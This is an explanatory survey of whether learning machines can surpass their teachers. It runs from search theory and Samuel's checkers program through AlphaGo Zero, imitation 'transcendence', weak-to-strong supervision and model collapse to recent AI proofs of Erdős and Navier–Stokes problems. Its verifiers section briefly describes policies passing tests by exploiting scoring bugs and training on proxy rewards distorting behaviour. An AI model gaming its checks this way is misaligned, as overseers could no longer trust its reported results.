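This limits how fast a search can be on average, but the search can still succeed. The machine with a million policies has no information about where the good one is, yet it finds it after about 500,000 tests on average. The theorem also applies to any search the designer does by hand, so it gives no reason to think that designers must be better than their machines.

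Real problems probably don't meet the theorem's conditions. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, explain that the theorem holds for a set of equally weighted problems exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the candidates' scores in any problem produces another problem in the set. In the physical world, similar designs usually perform similarly, and shuffling the scores would destroy that pattern. Ashby relied on the same kind of regularity in 1956 when he wrote that aircraft designers can move fairly directly towards the best design where strength and lightness vary smoothly. He thought chess was unusually hard because moving a rook one square can abruptly change the value of a position.

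A search algorithm still has to suit the regularities of its problem, so someone has to choose a suitable one or the machine has to find one by trial. *No Free Lunch Theorems* connects this with David Hume's problem of induction, the difficulty of justifying the belief that the future will resemble the past. People who learn from experience face that difficulty as much as machines do. In some self-play problems, where agents train together to produce a champion, some algorithms do better than others even on average over all possible problems.

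### Conservation of information

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher known for defending intelligent design, and the engineer Robert Marks went further, arguing that a successful search needs at least as much information as it appears to save. Let p be the probability that a blind search finds its target in a given number of tests, and q the probability that a better search does. They call log₂(q/p) the active information of the better search. If p is one in a million and q is one half, the active information is about 19 bits.

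Suppose someone chooses a search at random from all possible searches, spread evenly over the possible targets. The average chance of success is then p. At most a fraction p/q of the searches can succeed with probability q or more, since a larger share would raise the average above p. In the example, at most two searches in a million are this good, so picking one takes at least the 19 bits that it saves. Dembski and Marks concluded that when a search program does better than chance, its programmer has supplied the missing information.

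The arithmetic is sound but depends on an even spread. The mathematician Olle Häggström and the biologist Joseph Felsenstein criticised a similar assumption in Dembski's earlier use of the no-free-lunch theorems. They pointed out that organisms with similar genes usually have similar chances of survival, which would almost never happen if fitness were assigned at random. If ordinary physics produces such regularities, a simple search can exploit them even though no programmer put them there. Dembski and Marks can still ask why the world has these regularities, but that question is about physics, not what a programmer must know.

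Dembski and Marks's argument also does not show that a programmer must have the skill that the program acquires. "Keep whatever wins" is a short instruction, yet it picks out a suitable test for chess from countless unsuitable ones. The programmer who writes it has to know what counts as winning, but not how to win. A machine that tests all million policies is searching blindly, so it needs no active information, and it still finds the good one. Ashby could agree with Dembski and Marks that the information must come from somewhere, since he said where it came from.

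### Von Neumann's threshold

Selection can improve a design only if something can build the improved version. The mathematician John von Neumann considered whether machines could do this in lectures in the late 1940s. Living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and some lines of descent have become much more complex. One would expect machines to become simpler with each generation, though, because a machine tool is usually more complicated than the parts it makes, and an automaton that builds another seems to need a full description of it and the equipment to follow that description.

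Von Neumann imagined an automaton surrounded by spare parts. It has a constructor that can build any machine from a coded description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller that runs both and puts the copied description into the new machine. Given a description of itself, the automaton builds a complete replica. The constructor follows the description as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The description therefore does not have to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite series.

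If someone adds the plan of another device to the description, the automaton builds that device too, so it can produce something more complex than itself. A chance change to the added plan can also pass to later generations. Von Neumann concluded that automata below a threshold of complexity can only build simpler ones, while those above it can reproduce and build automata more complex than themselves. He had no exact measure of complexity and did not calculate the threshold.

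His conclusion is compatible with the bound on algorithmic complexity because the longer description counts as part of the automaton's input. A machine above the threshold can follow a better plan than its own, but that plan needs a source. Random changes can lengthen a plan, but most won't improve it, so something has to select the few that do.

### Verifiers, computation and feedback

A search can fail because its test is unreliable. Suppose the test in the million-policy example wrongly passes one bad policy in a thousand. About 1,000 bad policies will then pass along with the good one. A machine that stops at the first pass has about a one in a thousand chance of finding the good policy, so the test has supplied about 10 of the 20 bits. Repeating the test helps if its errors are random, but a policy that passes by exploiting a bug in the scoring program will pass every time.

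A test can also work as its designer intended and still measure the wrong thing. Ashby imagined a machine that would search for a way to organise society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. A very harsh police state might meet all three conditions. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) lists a similar limit of current systems: training against proxy rewards, which stand in for what developers want, distorts a model's behaviour.

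Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that checking proposals has become the bottleneck now that models can produce them so easily. If the same family of models supplies the proposals, the targets and the judgements, a rising score may only mean that the models' outputs have become more consistent with each other. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' revisions of their own text usually stop improving after a few rounds, and that models often fail to correct an error even when told where it is.

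A commentary on Ashby, *the legend of john henry's cerebellum*, concludes from this that the human brain is much better at spotting errors than any program that can run on present computers, and expects managing large organisations to remain intractable for AI. It offers no measurements to support this. Its view is more plausible for management than for games or formal proofs, where a simple procedure can check the result.

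Even with a perfect test, the search may take too long. Ashby considered a problem with a thousand components and a hundred options for each. Testing every combination at one a second would take about 10¹⁹⁹² years, and testing a million every microsecond would still take about 10¹⁹⁸⁰. If a machine could choose each component separately, it would need only 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at one a second. Most problems probably lie between these extremes, and Ashby admitted that nobody could estimate the time without studying the particular problem.

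He also calculated that a chess machine checking a million positions a second would take nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for each side. This is far too high, because he counted as if a player moved all ten men at once instead of one at a time. Ten men with six moves each give 60 choices, and four moves in succession give 60⁴, or about 13 million, which the same machine could check in 13 seconds. But each further move multiplies the work, so the short program that plays perfect noughts and crosses can't play perfect chess in any practical length of time.

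Calculation alone can't answer many questions. The rules of chess determine the best move, but finding out which of two drugs works better takes data. If a machine doesn't have enough data to answer that question, the data-processing inequality does apply, and the machine has to get more. Zenil and colleagues point out that it could do so without people, by reading instruments and running experiments.

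The share of outside data can even shrink over time. In the simple model that Zenil and colleagues use, each round of training mixes outside data with the model's own output, and the error falls by a fraction equal to the share of outside data in that round. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of the original, so it shrinks towards zero. If the shares fall faster, such as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the original error never goes away.

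Feedback also takes time. A computer can finish a game of chess in seconds, but a trial of an economic policy may take years. Ashby proposed searching in a model of the world instead. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams looked for an unknown planet with pencil and paper, working from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Ashby reckoned that they found Neptune in a few months, whereas a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. An astronomer still had to point a telescope at the predicted place to confirm the prediction.

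## Training experiments in which a learner outperforms its teachers

If the arguments about selection are right, a machine should be able to outperform its teacher, as long as it also learns from something else. Researchers have tested this since the 1950s. The teacher in their experiments may be a programmer, people whose games or answers the machine copies, or another machine.

### Samuel's checkers program

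Samuel's program chose its moves by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of features of the position. Samuel listed 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. He did not always know whether a feature was a good or a bad sign.

The program found the weights by using its own search as a teacher. It scored a position, then scored the game again at its next move by looking ahead. The later score was usually the better estimate because it included moves that the earlier one had left out. If the later score was higher, the program had probably undervalued the earlier position, so it gave more weight to the features that had counted in that position's favour.

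For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta copied its weights. After Alpha lost several games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case small changes could no longer improve its play. The program played extremely poorly in its first seven games. After about 20, some fairly good amateurs called it "tricky but beatable", and after 28 it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. Samuel reported in 1959 that the program could learn to play better than he did in 8 or 10 hours of play.

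Samuel fixed one feature by hand, the advantage in pieces, because it defined the program's goal. He pointed out that if he had reversed the sign of that feature, the program would have become better and better at giving its pieces away.

Eight years later the program still could not outplay masters. W. F. Hellman, the world champion, won all four games he played against it by mail in 1965, though it drew one hurried game with him over the board. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reports that the method of adjusting weights soon reached a plateau because the list of features was inadequate. Samuel had consulted some of the best players in the world, but they could not explain what they knew in terms a programmer could use. He had also made no progress on getting the program to invent features itself. The program could therefore find better weights than Samuel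 knew, but only for features that people had thought of.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Neural networks removed this dependence on a human list because they can learn their own features from the raw position. This mattered most in Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with stones. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that no scientist had found successful rules of thumb for judging Go positions, so programs had to learn them. AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, learned from human games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

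In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which had no human games to learn from. Its neural network takes a position and produces two things: a probability p for each possible move and a value v, which estimates who will win. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that it has not tried much. The share of simulations that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π. These usually favour stronger moves than p does, because they reflect what happened in the simulations. When the game ends, the rules supply the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ, to reduce

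l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong winner, and the second is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The last term discourages needlessly large weights in the network. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better move probabilities to imitate.

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and overtook the version that had beaten Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also compared self-play with imitation by training a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. That network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player beat it within the first day of training, so predicting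 experts' moves is a different skill from playing well.

A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used nearly the same method but also learned from human games, and it had beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 online. A program that learned from human examples could therefore still surpass people through later self-play, although the program trained without those examples became even stronger.

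AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and came to prefer variations they had not known. Human beginners learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences, early on, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in its training. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". This is fair if it refers to knowledge of how to play Go well, but DeepMind's researchers still supplied the rules, the search method and a type of network that suits Go.

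The same approach soon worked for other games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained separate copies of one program, AlphaZero, on chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training. Grandmasters had helped to design some of Stockfish's features. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games during those four hours, which would have taken a single chip more than two years. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the shogi champion program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws.

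The chess match was an imperfect test because Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed minute for each move. But AlphaZero searched far fewer positions, about 80,000 a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and won because its network was better at selecting which ones to search.

### Why an average expert never beats the best one

Self-play needs a game or something like it, but language models learn mostly by imitating people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a suspected limit, that an imitator can't surpass its teachers, and then showed how a learner can escape it.

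Suppose there are k experts, f₁ to f_k. Each gives a probability for every possible answer to a question, and each answer earns some reward. R(f) is the average reward that f earns on a set of test questions. A learner f̂ achieves transcendence if it earns more than the best of its experts:

R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

Assume that the experts are equally likely to answer each question, and that the learner has unlimited data and imitates perfectly. It then gives every answer with the average of the experts' probabilities. Its reward is the average of their rewards:

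R(f̂) = (R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)) / k

An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so perfect imitation never achieves transcendence.

The learner can avoid this by changing how it picks an answer. Language models have a setting called temperature, τ. At τ = 1, a model gives each answer with its predicted probability. At other temperatures, it in effect raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the more likely one rises to about 0.69 at τ = 0.5 and 0.98 at τ = 0.1. Near zero, the model almost always gives the most probable answer, which is the one most experts would have given, so low temperature works as a vote among the experts.

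Three judges show how much a vote can add. Each decides cases with two possible verdicts and is right in 60% of them, and their mistakes are independent. A learner that copies a randomly chosen judge is right 60% of the time. The majority is right when all three judges are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such judges, the vote is right about 98% of the time. If all the judges made the same mistakes, voting would gain nothing. Voting can also make a group less accurate than its members. If three independent judges were each right only 40% of the time, their majority vote would be right 35.2% of the time.

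Zhang and colleagues proved that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when always choosing the most probable answer beats the best expert. This can happen even with one teacher. If an expert plays the best move 70% of the time and a random move otherwise, the best move is its most common choice in every position, so a learner that always picks that choice plays perfectly.

### Chess models that beat the players they copied

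To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained three language models on human games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only the text of the games, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 (roughly beginner level), and the others had caps of 1300 and 1500. Each played 300 games against weak settings of Stockfish and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

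At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

Lowering the temperature improved most moves very little. For the model capped at 1000, it raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea of a vote, because weak players often play sensibly until they blunder. They blunder in different ways, so the sensible move remains the most popular.

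Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strongest model failed because its teachers were too alike. They found that players' choices in common positions varied less in the data with higher rating caps. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. Most 1500 players probably lack the same knowledge, so a vote among them can't supply it. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models and on positions common enough to compare, which are mostly openings and endgames.

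They also tested several language models on questions about Wikipedia passages and found that lower temperatures improved the answers. This supports the idea that low temperature removes errors, but the test doesn't show transcendence because they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text. They say their results give no evidence that a model can produce solutions no human expert could devise.

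### Pooling what different experts know

People usually differ in what they know, as well as in the mistakes they make. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated three ways an imitator can benefit from these differences. They invented a world of fictional people, places and facts so that a model could not already know the answers. They then gave simulated experts different parts of the truth about this world and trained models on what the experts wrote.

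*Skill denoising* works like a vote. In one experiment, each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. Although each expert was usually wrong, the right answer could still get the most votes because about 20 experts gave it on a typical question, while the other 80 were split among many wrong answers. In the example of the judges, there were only two verdicts, so wrong votes could not be split this way. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to 20%, as the argument about averages predicts.

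*Skill selection* works even when most people share a misconception, as long as those who know a subject write about it more. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test split equally between the two fields, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that copies the text scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, beating both experts without any vote. The proof about averages doesn't apply because it covers only the case where every expert is equally likely to answer every question. In the experiments, experts knew as little as 1% of the facts, and models reached nearly perfect accuracy when there were enough experts who mostly kept to what they knew.

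*Skill generalization* concerns questions that no expert can answer. For example, one expert might know who wrote a certain book, and another where that author was born, but no expert knows both facts, so none can say where the book's author was born. Models that had learned nearly all the separate facts answered only 34% of these questions correctly, against 20% for simple guessing strategies. Accuracy rose to over 60% when the researchers let the model write down the intermediate step (here, the author's name), which split the question into two that different experts could answer.

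These experiments show that each mechanism can work under controlled conditions, but not how much each contributes in a real language model, whose human sources often repeat one another's mistakes. Abreu and colleagues say their scheme leaves out skill discovery, in which a model acquires a skill its sources did not have.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In other experiments the teacher is a weaker machine. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Since no such general systems existed for them to test in 2023, they used a small model to stand in for the people. They trained it on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. The usual measure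 is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

A value of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained only on correct labels. For example, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports one task on which the weak model scored 83.8% and the ceiling was 93.4%. A student that recovered half the gap would score 88.6%.

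Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, on language tasks with a teacher about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. When they also rewarded GPT-4 during training for being confident in its answers, even when the teacher disagreed, it recovered nearly 80%. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) describes this result as close to GPT-3.5's level and notes that the student was right even on hard problems that the teacher got wrong.

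The student, GPT-4, could do this because it already knew far more than its teacher from training on a huge amount of human text. The weak labels mainly showed it which task to do. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a mathematical model in which the student can exceed its teacher if earlier training gave it a good starting point. Previous work had shown that learning can fail from a random start. In the model, the student first improves and then stops at a level that depends on the teacher's systematic errors.

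The method is not reliable yet. Burns and colleagues found that it worked poorly for training reward models, which predict which answers people will prefer, and that none of their improvements helped in every setting. In its own tests, the research group EleutherAI found that only the confidence term showed possible signs of consistent improvement. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that the student often did worse than its weak teachers when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. They had more success when they used several weak teachers and let the training procedure learn which ones to trust. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses the teacher's labels only for questions that the student probably can't answer by itself.

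### Does reinforcement learning add abilities to language models?

Since about 2024, developers have trained language models with reinforcement learning on problems that have checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. The model writes many solutions, and a program checks each one to determine the reward. AlphaGo Zero was trained similarly, but it started with random play instead of knowledge learned from people. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives language models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at using old ones.

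The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose that before reinforcement learning a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test, and that afterwards it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 5% to 60%. With 100 attempts per problem, the original model would solve over 99% of the problems on average, while the trained one would still solve only 60%. In this example, training makes the model more reliable but reduces the range of problems it can solve.

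Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found a milder version of this pattern in several families of models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. They concluded that the training mostly sharpened what the original models could already do, whereas imitating a stronger model could add new ways of reasoning.

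One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may reach some correct answers by luck or faulty reasoning, especially when the answer is a single whole number. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, and found that the trained model kept its lead on some mathematics tests even with many attempts.

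Another objection is that the training was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the original model was already strong, the researchers also saw the narrowing that Yue and colleagues had described.

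Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model new skills. They invented operations on strings of letters so that no model could have been trained on them before. They first taught a model each operation separately. Reinforcement learning on pairs of operations then taught it to combine them, even in longer combinations than it had practised. Training on correct examples of the same problems did not produce this ability. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add a skill, though the model built that skill from parts it already had.

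Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability that a model already has. It is more useful to count an ability as new if training lets a model find answers that it would not have found before in any practical number of attempts. With unlimited attempts, a language model would eventually write any proof, because it gives almost every text some tiny probability, much as Ashby's doodling child might write a correct equation. If that counted as an ability, no training could ever add one. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could have produced a perfect game by chance, but nobody would say that it could already play Go. By the practical standard, self-play clearly added abilities to AlphaGo Zero, while the evidence for language models is mixed and varies with the task and the length of training.

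### Model collapse

Learners can also be worse than their teachers. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second model on the first one's output, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, and later the text became repetitive and confused. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping a random 10% of the original data in each round made the decline much smaller.

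Chance alone can cause much of this. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand sentences, and each model learns from a thousand sentences that the previous one wrote. The probability that none of those sentences contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the fact has disappeared, no later model can recover it from the text it receives. Models also make errors, which later models copy and add to.

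Collapse is therefore most likely when each generation learns only from the previous one and nobody checks the output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing the old data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's output replaces the earlier data. If the output is added to the earlier data instead, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its value after the first generation. Experiments with language and image models showed the same difference.

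Checking the learner's output also helps. AlphaGo Zero learned without human data from millions of games it played against itself, and it kept improving because the rules of Go determined who won each game. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found that even an imperfect verifier can prevent model collapse if it is good enough at picking out the better examples.

Losing rare answers can lead to either collapse or transcendence. When the rare answers are blunders, as in the chess games, a vote among the experts removes them and the learner improves. But a vote also removes correct answers that only a few experts know. If developers then train new models only on the winning answers, they lose the variety that made the vote useful.

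### Which routes go beyond the teachers' pooled knowledge

It is easier for a learner to exceed each of its teachers than to exceed what they know together. Denoising and selection only let it exceed each teacher, because some of the teachers already had each right answer, and an editor who knew which of them to believe could have collected the answers. Combining facts goes a little further, since nobody may have known the conclusion, but it still follows from what the teachers wrote. Turing argued that working out such consequences can be a real achievement. There is also so much human writing that no person could read more than a tiny part of it, so a model that draws only on that writing may still exceed every individual by a wide margin.

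In weak-to-strong training, the student outperforms its supervisor, but most of what it adds comes from the human text it learned from earlier. If a machine already surpassed humanity, the method might help people supervise it and use its abilities, but it would not explain where those abilities came from.

The clearest way for a learner to exceed its teachers' combined knowledge is to learn from results that no teacher supplied. Samuel's checkers program learned its weights this way, though not its features, and AlphaGo Zero learned all of its play this way. Both depended on a game with exact rules and an easy, reliable test of success. Language models trained by reinforcement learning have such tests in mathematics and programming, but they start from human text, so a high score doesn't show whether they found a new method or retrieved an old one. To find out, researchers have to compare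 each model with the version before this training and search existing human writing for its solutions.

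## Discoveries and works produced by deployed AI systems

When an AI system solves a problem that nobody had solved before, it can't have copied the answer. Open problems are therefore a better test than exam questions of whether machines can go beyond what people collectively know. But the results are harder to interpret, because companies choose which successes to announce and people often help the systems.

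### What counts as a machine discovery

A claim that an AI produced something greater than people had produced needs evidence that the result is new, correct and valuable, and that the AI did enough of the work to be credited with it.

The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. Only the second kind gives people something they did not already have. A child who proves unaided that there is no largest prime number is being creative, even though Euclid proved it over two thousand years ago. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences in Go that human players already knew.

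Finding an existing solution is easily mistaken for discovering a new one. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, objected because GPT-5 had found published solutions he didn't know about. "Open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. Finding the papers was useful, but people had already solved the problems.

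A result can also be new and correct without being very important. Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and some stayed open mainly because few mathematicians tried them. A machine that solves one of these may have outdone only a few people who worked on it briefly.

The AI's share of the work varies. A person may choose the problem, suggest the main idea, throw out bad attempts or write up the result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes the mathematical arguments to the company's AI. OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the computer-checked versions. The paper argues that putting a person's name on a proof generated entirely by an AI would misrepresent both.

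### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

Correctness is easiest to check in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. If a proof passes, readers don't have to trust whoever or whatever wrote it. But as SiliconANGLE points out, a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the open problem, and to judge whether the result matters.

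The ten results OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026 came from an early version of its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI put the cost of each solution at under $2,000, but in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) observed that the company didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, designed a test that counts failures as well as successes. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems then open on his website, looking for the hardest and most interesting. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, each solution had to be good enough for a high-level journal if a person had produced it. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult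 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, and it must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. Nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 in August 2026, so the models could not have learned one in training.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two problems and that four other models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, which cost $218, and proved another for $247.

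Epoch AI then gave Astra many more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved five problems in all. It solved two of them on every attempt and the other three on only some. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts, including the failed ones, cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

In one respect the test may understate what models can do, because they have to write the proof in Lean as well as find it. Earlier in 2026 an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The ordinary proof took 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

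The September score was also soon out of date. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems between them, many in a single release by OpenAI.

Some AI proofs have also given mathematicians new methods. Quanta Magazine describes one that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques led to solutions to other important problems. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, said that such AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

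### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Let u be the velocity of a fluid of constant density, p its pressure divided by the density, ν its viscosity and f the outside force on each unit of mass. Then

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid can't be compressed. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth or might develop a singularity, where the speed grows without bound in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

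On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that AI agents had found a flow with a singularity. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, speeding up as it shrinks. Anyone can invent a flow that blows up and solve the equation for the force it needs, but that force will usually blow up too. In OpenAI's solution, the other terms in the equation become huge but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

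This establishes statements C and D in the official description of the problem, either of which is enough for a solution. Both allow an outside force, and the proof does not show whether a fluid can develop a singularity without one.

The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and check it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

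OpenAI's staff steered the agents. They chose the problem and told different groups to try to prove or disprove smoothness. When a smaller group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. This steering may have mattered a great deal, but a research director does similar work, and few people would say that a director who does only this has found the proof.

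The agents also relied on earlier human mathematics. Quanta Magazine traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. They combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into a single solution with a singularity, but the force this required was not smooth. OpenAI's agents overcame that last obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

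Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were close behind OpenAI and, on one problem, ahead of it. They had spent most of a year on related questions with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof that a fluid without viscosity can form a singularity under an outside force. OpenAI accepts that they proved this first. It started its own effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems.

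Buckmaster had put all his drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which he says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, and points out that the two proofs differ significantly. It considers it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it cannot rule this out. Outsiders can't tell how much this possibility matters without access to the training data.

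The Lean check is strong evidence that the proof is correct, provided the formal statement matches the official problem. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Institute considers the problem apparently solved but still has to examine the proof, which takes a long time under its rules.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from the same unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results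 from unreleased frontier AI model* notes that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. People therefore probably steered these proofs much less than the Navier–Stokes proof.

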